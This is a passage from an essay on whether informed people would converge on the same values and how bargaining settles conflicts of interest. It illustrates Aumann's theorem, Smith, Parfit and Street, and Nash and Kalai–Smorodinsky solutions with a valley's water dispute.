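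crazy88 and the co-author would replace the single adviser with a parliament of possible versions of the person, who vote and trade with one another. Nobody then has to live more than one life, and the versions from different ages all get a say. They offer this as a way of estimating what someone values, for use in extrapolated volition, a proposal for setting an AI system's goals, and not as a definition of her good. It comes at a price, however, because a person's own interest becomes a compromise between her possible selves, and someone has to decide how many seats each of them gets.

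For most disputes in the valley, Norlin's modest version is enough. To decide whether to drain a marsh, the fishers need to know about the wells and the young salmon, not about every life they might have led. Rosati's objection applies again when a decision would change what kind of people live there. If the valley gives up fishing for good, children may grow up not understanding what their grandparents saw in it, and the grandparents may not see the appeal of the new life. No amount of information about water would enable either generation to compare the two ways of life.

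Even a perfect adviser would sometimes recommend things that are not in the person's interest. Rosati notes that such theories need refining because even fully informed people can want things that are no part of their own good. A fisher might know everything and still want the weirs gone for the river's sake, even if that left him worse off. Removing them would serve one of his values, but it would be a mistake to count that as a benefit to him. His adviser also speaks only for him, and the farmers' advisers might not agree.

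### Two men who agree to a duel

Two people can each be clear about what they want and still agree only because at least one of them is wrong. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, though either may back down. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each thinks he has at least an 85 per cent chance of winning.

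If each man believes he has exactly an 85 per cent chance of winning, he expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from the duel. That is slightly better than the 0 he gets by staying in bed, so both men consent. But only one can win, so their chances cannot add up to 170 per cent. The table shows what each would expect if they agreed on each man's chance of winning.

| What the men believe | First man expects | Second man expects |
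|---|---|---|
| Each gives himself an 85% chance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both think the chances are even | −2 | −2 |
| Both give the first man an 85% chance | 0.10 | −4.10 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 |

No shared belief would make both of them want to fight. If *p* is the chance that the first man wins, he expects *p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 5, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 5/6. The second man expects (1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 1 − 6*p*, which is above zero only when *p* is less than 1/6. The two expectations add up to −4 whatever *p* is.

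Economists often assume a Pareto condition, under which society should prefer one option to another if every member does. This condition would require society to prefer the duel. Gilboa and colleagues call the agreement *spurious unanimity* because the men's disagreement about which outcome is better cancels out their disagreement about which is likely. Mongin (2016), written in 1997, uses the term in the same sense.

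Earlier theorists had shown that, under the full Pareto condition, no general method can average people's beliefs as well as their tastes without making one person a dictator. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by applying the condition only to what they call lotteries, options for which everyone agrees how likely each outcome is. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities and utilities are weighted sums of its members' probabilities and utilities, respectively. With equal weights, society would value either man's victory at (1 − 5)/2 = −2 and so prefer no duel, although both men prefer to fight.

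Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add a different check to unanimity. There must be a single belief that, if everyone held it, would give each person a reason to agree. The duel fails this check, but a timetable that gives the fishers ten days of water while the crops wait can pass, because both groups can gain from it while agreeing on all the facts. The economists accept trades that rest on different tastes because, they say, tastes cannot be wrong. This is too generous, since a fisher who has talked himself out of wanting salmon may sell his fishing rights for very little, and the sale would pass their check.

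Another proposal, by Danan and colleagues (2016), is for society to respect unanimity wherever people's tastes agree about the outcomes at stake. Under this rule, the valley could act on a unanimous vote about the wells even if people disagreed about the chemistry, because everyone wants clean water. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) develops a variant of the proposal.

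Holding the same beliefs is not always enough either. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", in which people agree about the odds only because each has different private information. Suppose the farmers and the fishers both think the old weir will probably last the winter, and neither group wants to pay for repairs. The farmers know about a crack on the upstream side, and the fishers about one on the downstream side. Either crack alone would be harmless, but with both, the weir is about to give way. Under the restricted condition of 2004, the valley should leave the weir alone, since everyone agrees about both the odds and the money. If the two groups talked, they would learn about both cracks and see that the weir needs mending, which is a good reason for people to exchange what they know before they vote.

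### Who may say what people really want

Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society cannot use the men's consent to justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it. In the other cases too, showing that people misjudge their interests does not by itself entitle someone else to decide for them.

Gilabert discusses what the philosopher Sally Haslanger calls the Critical Dilemma. If a critic judges a community by outside standards, he risks paternalism or worse. If he relies on standards its members already accept, he may never get past their ideology. For example, people in a valley may themselves believe that the river belongs to the mill.

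Gilabert replies that a claim about someone's good can be true even if nobody has the right to impose it on her. People have a right to a say in how others promote their well-being. They are often better placed than others to know what benefits them, and running one's own life is arguably part of a good life. A critic who takes this seriously will offer people options and let them choose.

The philosopher Robin Celikates goes further and wants critics to focus on removing whatever prevents people from reflecting for themselves, to avoid treating them as "dopes". Gilabert agrees with much of this but doubts that critics can avoid judging what is good. Critics choose to work with feminists and not with white supremacists, and they could hardly explain why without such a judgement. Gilabert would rather they state it openly, as a claim that others may reject.

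Geuss's rule that the agents are the final judges supports this answer, and so does Habermas's insistence that an advocate's findings are only hypothetical. Together they meet the objection insofar as it concerns the critic's authority. They are less successful against a critic who dismisses all disagreement. Whenever people reject the interest he ascribes to them, he can repeat that they are still deceived and must reflect again, until they agree with him.

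He can avoid this only by saying in advance what would change his mind. Someone who believes the valley needs its marsh could publish the tests on the wells, restock one stretch of the river with salmon, and let people live with both for a few years before they vote again. If they still choose to drain the marsh, and can explain where they will get their water, he should accept that he was probably wrong about what they wanted.

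## Would informed and rational agents want the same things?

People in the valley may still disagree about the marsh after the test results for the wells come back. One household may doubt the results, so its disagreement with its neighbours is about beliefs. Another may accept every figure and still want the pasture, so its disagreement is about desires. Under ideal conditions, we can expect people to come to share their beliefs, but it is much less clear that they would come to share their desires.

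### When beliefs must agree

The best-known result about belief comes from the mathematician Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people start with the same *prior*, meaning they assign the same probabilities before either learns anything in private. Each then receives some information and revises her probability for an event, which gives her a *posterior*. Aumann proved that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they are equal. Common knowledge requires that each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows hers, knows that the other knows that she knows, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors and trust each other have common knowledge of them.

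The proof starts with the set of cases consistent with what the two people commonly know. The first person's possible private information divides this set into parts. Her posterior for the event must be the same in every part, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge, so it is also the event's probability over the whole set. The same holds for the second person. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability over the whole set, and their posteriors must match.

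Merely knowing the other person's figure is not enough, as Aumann shows with an example of four equally likely cases. In a version set in the valley, someone emptied either the upper or the lower trough of sheep dip last night, and the dip from either trough had an even chance of reaching the well. A farmer saw which trough it was. A fisher has dipped a test strip in the well, but the strip reacts only to the brand of dip in the lower trough.

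| Case | Trough | Did the dip reach the well? | Fisher's strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper | Yes | No change |
| 2 | Upper | No | No change |
| 3 | Lower | No | No change |
| 4 | Lower | Yes | Changes colour |

Suppose case 1 is true. The farmer knows it was the upper trough, so she puts the chance that the well is polluted at 1/2. The fisher can rule out only case 4, so he puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, because the farmer knows that the strip can't have changed colour, and the fisher knows that the farmer would say 1/2 whichever trough she saw. They still disagree because the fisher thinks case 3 is possible, and in case 3 the farmer would not know what his strip showed.

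Now the fisher says "one in three" aloud. The farmer already knew that, and she still says "one in two". If she had seen someone empty the lower trough, she would have learned from his remark that the well was safe. Since she hasn't changed her estimate, he concludes that she saw someone empty the upper trough, and he changes his own estimate to one in two. They now agree, although they only told each other numbers that both already knew.

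Agreement can take longer when people don't know how much evidence each other's estimates are based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people privately toss a coin whose bias they know nothing about. Someone who gets one head in one toss should put the chance of a head on the next toss at 2/3, but so should someone who gets three heads in four. If one person got a head and the other a tail, and each knows that the other tossed only once, they can both move straight to 1/2. If they don't know how many times the other tossed, they may have to exchange and revise their estimates several times.

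The theorem also implies that the two duellists could not both go on believing they had an 85 per cent chance of winning if they shared a prior and had told each other their odds.

Real people often keep disagreeing, most likely because they don't meet the conditions. Aumann takes the common prior assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann admits that people who respect each other's opinions may still "disagree heartily", which could count against Harsanyi, though he adds that they may suspect each other of bias. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* objects that Harsanyi's idea supports only the claim that rational people start from the same prior, not that they know which prior it is. A farmer who grew up hearing that chemists always side with the fishers may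 reason correctly from the chemist's report and still not be persuaded.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem applies only to probabilities. If the farmers and fishers both put the chance of a dry August at 70 per cent, the farmers would still want the water on their fields.

### Smith's argument that desires would converge

To get a similar result for desires, one would have to show that information and good reasoning constrain what people want as well as what they believe. The philosopher Michael Smith tried to show this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, describes the problem of the title. People take moral claims to be objective and expect them to motivate those who accept them, but on a common theory what motivates a person depends on her own desires. Smith's solution was that the desires of fully rational people would be the same. Sobel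 (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational.
2. To be fully rational, she must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly. Her desires must also form a coherent whole.
3. Reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances. Otherwise people who argued about what there is reason to do would be talking past each other, and reasons would depend on desires that people merely happen to have.
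4. So there are reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires.
5. They probably would, because moral argument tends to bring people to agree.

Smith thought the best explanation of that tendency was that people were converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths". He pointed out that argument had helped end disputes that once looked as hard to resolve as today's.

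Differences of taste seem to refute Smith, since no amount of reasoning will make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith replies that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the bar that serves good wine. Sobel thinks this reply works for tastes but not for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be cruel. For Smith to be right, all rational agents would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also share the ideals. Some people even treat dressing fashionably as an ideal, and want to keep it up whether or not they still care about it.

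Sobel also rejects the third step. Two people can argue about whether a particular fisher has a reason to sell his boat, and one of them can be wrong, even if the answer depends on what that fisher would want. Sobel also doesn't see why a reason must disappear because the desire behind it is optional. He likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, and that gives him a reason to choose it. If Smith were right and rational agents failed to converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

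Sobel is also unimpressed by the history of moral agreement. Much of the argument that produced it contained errors of fact and logic, and much of it was aimed at people in no position to object. Often the two sides already shared a moral vocabulary, or the speaker persuaded people for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. Smith needs examples in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because the reasoning was good. Sobel doesn't claim that such examples can't exist, but he says Smith has not supplied them.

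Thirty years later, Smith largely conceded the point in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). He explains that his theory needed every possible rational being to converge, because agreement among the people who happen to exist could be an accident. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises as carefully as anyone could. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say which of them is fully rational, Smith would have to say whose premises deserve belief. He found no way to do that without assuming the conclusions that convergence was supposed to establish, and he now calls that part of his book a failure.

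Smith instead defends a narrower convergence. He defines an agent as something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Agents can be better or worse at this, just as parasites can be better or worse at living off a host. The best possible agents would reliably do what they have reason to do, even when other people or their own later selves might get in the way. Smith argues that this reliability requires every ideal agent to desire that everyone be able to learn and to act on their desires, and that she herself not interfere with anyone who does so.

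An agent has a clear reason to want *others* to have these desires, since a fisher, for example, is safer if the farmers don't want to interfere with him. But it is less clear what mistake a farmer makes if she lacks them, and Smith defers the argument that his picture of an ideal agent is the best one. Even if he is right, the two desires would do little to settle who should get the water in August, because whichever group takes it leaves the other less able to do what it wants.

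### Parfit's mountain

The British philosopher Derek Parfit hoped that people's beliefs about what matters would converge. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that ethics without religion was still very young, and that nobody could yet predict whether everyone would come to agree, as they do in mathematics. Smith endorsed this passage, but Sobel points out that it weakens Smith's own case. If most past agreement rested on religious authority, it is weak evidence of what people would agree on without that authority.

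By the time of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit was more confident. He thought people would hold similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He was troubled that moral philosophers, who come closer than most to meeting these conditions, still disagree. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Parfit tried to show that three leading schools of moral theory do not disagree in this way about which acts are right.

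Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, summarises Parfit's attempt to show that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists can agree on the same principles. Parfit's Kantians accept the principles that everyone could rationally will. Parfit argues that these are the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, which is what his consequentialists want. They are also probably the ones that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the contractualists' test. Parfit compared the three schools to climbers going up different sides of the same mountain.

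The argument depends on the premise that everyone has reasons to want the outcome that is best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. A fisher might well reject that premise if the impartially best outcome would take away his livelihood. Defenders of all three schools have also complained that Parfit misdescribes their views.

Baumann grants the convergence for the sake of argument but objects that the schools would still disagree about *why* an act is right. A consequentialist thinks keeping dip out of the wells is right because of the results, and a Kantian thinks it is right because everyone could will the rule. This disagreement matters for Parfit's claim that ethics has discoverable truths, which is Baumann's subject. It matters much less to people deciding what to do about the wells, although they would not have a full consensus by Habermas's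 standard, since different reasons would have convinced them. Parfit (2017) also says in *Responses* that some normative questions have no answer, and even perfect thinkers would have nothing to converge on in those cases.

### Coherent eccentrics

One of Parfit's own examples counts against convergence. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational.

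The philosopher Sharon Street disagrees in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), arguing that such "ideally coherent eccentrics" need not be making any mistake, as long as their aims fit together. Another example is a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and has thought the matter through. In her view, what matters to a creature depends on the values it starts from, and reasoning alone would not lead every creature to the same values.

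Describing a coherent eccentric is harder than it sounds. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference (2009)*, a blog post, discusses Street's point about a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If his indifference ends when Tuesday begins, his earlier self will have booked an agonising operation that his Tuesday self bitterly regrets, so the two selves are in conflict. But Street needs only one coherent eccentric to refute a claim about every possible rational agent, and the Caligula has no such conflict.

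The arguments for and against convergence need different premises. Smith's original argument works only if information and coherence would lead all agents to the same desires, whatever they wanted to begin with. Sobel only has to deny that anyone has shown this. Street makes the bolder claim that an agent could be coherent, fully informed and alien to us without having missed anything. Parfit can admit that the eccentric is coherent but reply that he has missed the fact that agony is bad whichever day it occurs. That reply requires truths about reasons that don't depend on anyone's desires. For the agreement to affect what people do, they must also want what they believe they have reason to want.

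Smith's premise seems too strong, since very different sets of desires can each be coherent. Parfit's premise avoids that objection, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it in a way that would satisfy Street. Neither side's argument is much use for understanding neighbours in a valley, who share a great deal that Caligula and the Tuesday man do not.

### Wanting the same thing for oneself

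Even if Smith's original argument had succeeded, people would still have had plenty to fight about, because the desires he expected to converge were partly about the person who has them. In Sobel's example, two people who each want the larger slice of a cake have the same desire in Smith's sense, "that I get the larger slice", but they are in conflict. If they both want the same one of them to get it, their desires differ in Smith's sense, but they don't conflict because they want the same state of the world.

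Agents can want the same thing and still come into conflict. Two drowning sailors who each want only to survive will fight over a single life jacket. Kant made this point with a joke about King Francis I of France, who supposedly said that he and his brother Charles were in harmony because they both wanted Milan.

The important question for ending conflicts, then, is whether informed people would want the same state of the world. Each family in the valley wants to keep its own living, and a farmer who learns how much the fishers need the water has no reason to give it up unless she also cares about them. Hearing about their lives may lead her to care, but she could also know all about them and remain indifferent.

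### Where more reflection might lead

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most people with power would eventually come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. Their essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is about a future in which people have superintelligent advisers and enormous wealth. They conclude that such convergence is unlikely, even in fairly good conditions.

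People today widely agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this agreement will last, because these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences will both want a cure for malaria. If technology let them pursue their aims much further, one might choose undifferentiated bliss and the other a life full of projects, and each might find the other's choice nearly worthless.

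Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may diverge as they reflect more. Two walkers who set out from the same spot will be close together after 10 metres whatever directions they take, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction will have put them far apart.

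The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing draws them together. If both were heading for the same lighthouse, they would get closer the further they walked. Forethought's essay describes reflection as an "at least partially random walk", but Parfit and Street disagree about whether anything draws the walkers together. Still, the comparison shows that agreement among people who have hardly begun to reflect is weak evidence of where they would end up.

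Past moral progress doesn't reassure Moorhouse and MacAskill either. The spread of liberal values might be an accident of history, or those values might suit industrial economies and lose their advantage when the economy changes. Much of the progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organised, which chickens and people who don't yet exist cannot do. Better advisers would correct errors of fact and logic, but people could choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do now, or ignore advice they dislike.

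The essay's main argument doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. Even if there are, as moral realists believe, most people might find them strange. If believing a moral claim necessarily motivates a person, people may avoid learning truths that would lead them to make large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and not act on it, like someone who accepts that she ought to give more to charity but doesn't give more.

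If there are no such truths, people might still converge on what they would want after an ideal process of reflection. But each person has to decide what counts as ideal, including how much weight to give her first intuitions and how far to let arguments move her away from them. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open questions "free parameters" and see no reason why different people would settle them all the same way.

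The argument about realism is the weaker of the two because it rests on a guess that the moral truth would seem alien. The argument about free parameters is better, but its strength depends on what counts as success. Moorhouse and MacAskill argued earlier that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available, so on their view people who agree about nearly everything could still fail to achieve it. A valley council doesn't need that kind of agreement to fix the wells, so its members can disagree about which experiences are best.

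A reader makes a related objection in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of the Forethought series. The series itself suggests that humanity will probably miss the narrow target, so this reader would rather "improve the ship", meaning make society better at moving from worse conditions to better ones. This seems right at least about agreement, because people can often tell that one arrangement is better than another without sharing a picture of the best, although they may disagree later.

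In the same discussion, Moorhouse says one can coherently trust that the processes guiding the future will converge on what is valuable, or that they will come close enough to one's own reflective values. He thinks both positions are less tenable than they look, though not "totally doomed". He also thinks people who want the future to remain recognisably human may disagree with those who would welcome successors with very different values. Both groups want to avoid catastrophe, so their disagreement may not show until that danger has passed. He and MacAskill are more hopeful that people with different values will trade with each other than that they will come to share the same values.

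### What better information can settle

Better information should settle a dispute between people who want the same outcome but disagree about how to get it, if they trust one another's evidence. It should also settle many disputes that look moral. In an example from Forethought's essay, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

A simple way to find out whether a dispute is of this kind is to ask each side what it would do if the other side were right about the facts. A farmer who would leave the marsh alone if draining it endangered the wells is arguing about the risk to the wells. If she would drain it anyway, more tests won't change her mind.

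Disagreements about ultimate values are harder to predict. Sobel's doubts apply most strongly to agents with nothing in common, so neighbours who share a language and an upbringing are more likely to agree than Shinger and Caligula would be. Some of them will still hold ideals that they would keep however much they reflected, and no argument considered here shows that they must be mistaken.

When people want the same scarce thing for themselves, information can even make agreement harder. Before the winter, the farmers and the fishers might agree to share the cost of repairing whichever bank of the river floods. If they then learned from a perfect forecast that the farmers' bank would flood, the fishers would have good reason to pull out.

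## How bargaining settles a conflict of interests

Suppose a reservoir above the valley holds 100 units of water in August, and its sluice has two locks. The farmers keep the key to one and the fishers keep the key to the other. Everyone agrees about the facts, but each group wants as much water as it can get. They will have to bargain, and the result depends on what they could agree to and what happens if they don't agree.

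### What each side can refuse

A bargaining problem in Roth's sense consists of the *feasible set*, which contains the payoff pairs that the two sides could reach by agreeing, and the disagreement point. Agreement requires both sides, but, as Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, either side alone can cause disagreement.

Suppose each unit of water is worth one unit of payoff to whoever gets it. The feasible set is then every pair of non-negative payoffs that adds up to 100 or less. If the sluice stays shut, the water evaporates, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

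Nash concluded that the two sides should settle on the feasible pair of payoffs with the largest product of gains. A side's gain is its payoff minus what it would get without a deal. If the farmers get *x*, the product is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 50, so each group gets 50 units.

Now suppose the dam leaks. If the sluice stayed shut all month, 40 units would seep into the farmers' lower fields and the rest would evaporate. The disagreement point is now (40, 0), and the product is (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 70. The farmers get 70 units and the fishers 30, because they split equally the 60 units that agreement saves from evaporating, and the farmers also keep the 40 they would have had anyway. More generally, if the farmers would get *a* units without a deal and the fishers *b*, the farmers get (100 + *a* − *b*)/2 with one, so each extra unit a group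 would have without a deal raises its share by half a unit.

The farmers did nothing to deserve the leak. It changed their power to refuse a deal but not the merits of either claim, since the crops and the fish need as much water as before. Whether a deal that starts from such an accident can be fair is a separate question.

### Nash's four axioms

Nash did not begin with the product. He began with conditions that any reasonable solution should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. In the wording that Kıbrıs uses, the conditions are:

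1. **Pareto efficiency.** No other feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for no one.
2. **Symmetry.** If the two sides could swap places without changing the problem, they get equal payoffs.
3. **Scale invariance.** The agreement does not depend on the units or the zero point that someone uses to write down a side's payoffs.
4. **Contraction independence.** If some possible agreements drop out, but the one the sides would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

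Nash built scale invariance into his definition of utility and numbered only the other three conditions as assumptions about bargaining. He took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. He defended contraction independence by arguing that two people who would settle on a certain deal should be willing to promise in advance not to consider some of the other deals.

The proof begins by rescaling the payoffs so that the feasible pair with the largest product of gains is (1, 1) and the disagreement point is (0, 0). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2. If (3, 0) were feasible, for example, the two sides could agree to a lottery with a one in ten chance of (3, 0) and otherwise (1, 1). That would give them (1.2, 0.9) on average, with a product of 1.08, so (1, 1) would not have had the largest product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which no pair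 adds up to more than 2. In that larger set, the solution must be (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency. By contraction independence, (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem.

Because Nash's solution is scale invariant, it involves no judgement about which side benefits more. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff that the candidate wants high and the EU wants low. Nash's rule sets the tariff at one half, and so does the *egalitarian rule*, which gives both sides equal gains. If the numbers that represent the EU's payoffs are doubled, Nash's rule keeps the tariff at one half, but the egalitarian rule moves it to two thirds. Anyone who wants equal gains must therefore first decide how to compare one side's gains with the other's.

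Nash meant his solution to describe what rational bargainers would do, though an arbitrator could also use it as a recommendation. As a description, it needs some account of how they would reach it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein supplied one with a game in which two people take turns to propose a split until one of them accepts. Suppose they are dividing 100, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal to both by a tenth. The responder could wait a round and become the proposer, so the proposer has to offer just enough to make waiting no better. If a proposer can expect *x*, the responder must get 0.9*x*, so *x* + 0.9*x* = 100 and the split is 52.6 to 47.4. If each round reduces the value by only one per cent, the split is 50.3 to 49.7. Kıbrıs reports that, in general, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the players become more patient.

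The turn-taking game also shows that the disagreement point should be read as what each side gets while the dispute lasts, not what it could get by leaving. The leak helps the farmers because water reaches their fields throughout the dispute. If instead a neighbouring valley offered them 40 units on condition that they gave up the reservoir, the offer would do little for them in such a game, because the fishers know that the farmers would rather have 50 units than 40.

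### A side that can't afford to gamble

Now suppose the dam is sound again and the fishers' payoff is the square root of their share. The first few units save the salmon run, and later ones matter less and less. All 100 units are worth 10 to the fishers and 25 units are worth 5, so they would accept 25 units for certain instead of an even chance of getting all 100 or none. The farmers still value every unit equally.

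The product is now *x*√(100 − *x*). It and its square, *x*²(100 − *x*), are both largest at *x* = 66.7. The farmers get 66.7 units and the fishers 33.3, although both would still get nothing if talks failed.

*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) explains this with a simple model. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that talks break down. A player who dislikes risk is less willing to push and so gets the smaller share. The fishers in this example get less water because they need it more urgently.

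Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule based on each side's *aspiration*, the most it could get from any deal that leaves the other side no worse off than disagreement. The rule picks the efficient outcome at which both sides get the same fraction of the way from their fallbacks to their aspirations. The farmers' aspiration is 100 and the fishers' is √100, or 10, so the farmers' share *x* must satisfy *x*/100 = √(100 − *x*)/10. Writing *s* for *x*/100 gives *s*² + *s* = 1, so *s* is about 0.618. The farmers get 61.8 units and the fishers 38.2, and each group's payoff is 61.8 per cent of its aspiration.

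Both rules satisfy efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but only Nash's satisfies contraction independence. In the earlier case, where both sides value every unit equally, suppose the fishers can use at most 50 units because the channel can carry no more. Nash's rule still gives each side 50, since that deal is still available. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the fishers' aspiration falls from 100 to 50, so they get 33.3 units and the other side gets 66.7, even though the original deal was within the new limit.

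Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that a side not end up worse off when new possibilities open up and the other side's aspiration stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the two groups run the reservoir as a business in which either could make 100 if the other made nothing, or both could make 75. Nash's rule gives each 75. A new pump then lets the farmers make 100 while the fishers make 70. Whatever the farmers take, the fishers can now have at least as much as before, but under Nash's rule they drop from 75 to 70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both get 76.9.

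Contraction independence seems right for people who consider only the deals available to them. But bargainers often point to what they might have had, and if a rule would make the fishers worse off when the pump improves, they have a reason to sabotage the improvement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule removes only part of that problem, because an improvement that raises the other side's aspiration can still leave a group worse off.

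### Threats

In 1950 Nash considered only cases in which neither side can affect the other without its consent. But the fishers can block the road to the market without the farmers' consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to such cases.

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarise Nash's account as a two-stage game. Each side first chooses a threat, and the two threats determine the disagreement point, which is what happens if there is no deal. The sides then get what Nash's earlier solution gives them from that point. Each therefore chooses the threat that will bring it the best deal, given the other's threat.

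Suppose the fishers threaten to block the road, which would cost them 10 and the farmers 30. With every unit again worth the same to both, the disagreement point becomes (−30, −10), and the farmers get (100 − 30 + 10)/2 = 40 units. The fishers gain ten units by threatening to do something that would hurt them too. If the farmers reply with a threat to muddy the spawning beds, at a cost of 5 to themselves and 25 to the fishers, the disagreement point becomes (−35, −35) and the split returns to 50 each. Neither group is then better off than it was without threats, but a group that withdrew its threat while the other's remained would get only 40. In this linear case, a threat helps the group that makes it if carrying it out would cost the other group more.

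In Nash's theory the two sides always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat, but each side has to believe that the other would. Once talks had failed, blocking the road would leave the fishers 10 worse off and gain them nothing, so sensible fishers would stay at home. Nash assumed that both sides could bind themselves in advance to carry out their threats. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, rebuilt his game with alternating offers and a risk of breakdown, including one version without commitment, and got different results. They could recover the original results only by adding assumptions that they think are implicit in the standard analysis. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

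The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people in conflict make such commitments believable. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) treats bargaining as tactical, with each side considering the expectations its actions will create. Its examples range from threatening massive retaliation to taking the right of way from a taxi.

In their 2007 model, Abreu and Pearce find that the side that seems more stubborn does not necessarily do better by demanding more. Each side has a small chance of being a type that never gives way, and rational players can pretend to be that type. Say the farmers insist on 50 units of water and the fishers on 70, and neither gets any while they wait. Fishers who give in get 50, and by holding out they hope for another 20. They will keep waiting only if rational farmers give in at 50/20, or 2.5, times the rate of interest. Farmers who give in get 30 and also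 hope for another 20 by holding out, so to keep them waiting, rational fishers need to give in at only 1.5 times the rate of interest.

Since rational farmers would give in sooner, farmers who hold out soon look like people who will never give in. The fishers can't build that reputation as fast, so when truly stubborn people are rare, rational fishers give in at the start with a probability close to one. As truly stubborn people become ever rarer, each side's outcome approaches what Nash's theory of threats predicts. Like most results about reputation, this one depends on both sides knowing which kinds of stubborn people might exist.

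### Why bargainers hide what they want

Nash assumed that each side knows the other's tastes completely. If they don't, then for every figure in the reservoir example, one side has a reason to mislead the other. Farmers who convince the fishers that a sound dam leaks will get 70 units instead of 50. Fishers whose payoff is the square root of their share get 33.3 units if they admit it and 50 if they convince the farmers that they value every unit equally.

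Kıbrıs works out a version of this for the tariff negotiation, in which each side reports its attitude to risk and Nash's rule sets the tariff. Each side does better by claiming not to mind risk, whatever the other reports. If the candidate country admits that it minds risk and the EU claims not to, the tariff falls from a half to a third. Both will therefore claim not to mind risk, and an observer can't tell from the negotiation which of them is afraid of failure.

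### How much talk can convey

Bargainers do have something to gain from telling each other the truth, as long as their interests partly coincide. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much they can say and be believed. (This is the economist Joel Sobel, not the philosopher who disagreed with Smith.)

Suppose a sluice-keeper decides how much water to release. Only the farmers know how much the fields need, a number *n* that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The keeper wants to release exactly *n*. The farmers want *n* + *b*, where *b* is their bias. Each side loses the square of the difference between the amount released and the amount it wants. The farmers can say anything without penalty, and the keeper can't check it.

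If the keeper believed exact figures, the farmers would add *b* to theirs. She would know that and subtract it, and they would add more. They can credibly tell her only a range. If she hears that *n* lies in a certain interval, she releases its midpoint. The intervals must be such that the farmers never want to name the wrong one.

Take two neighbouring intervals, one from *r* to *s* and the next from *s* to *t*. Farmers whose need is exactly *s* must not care which one they name, so the amount they want, *s* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

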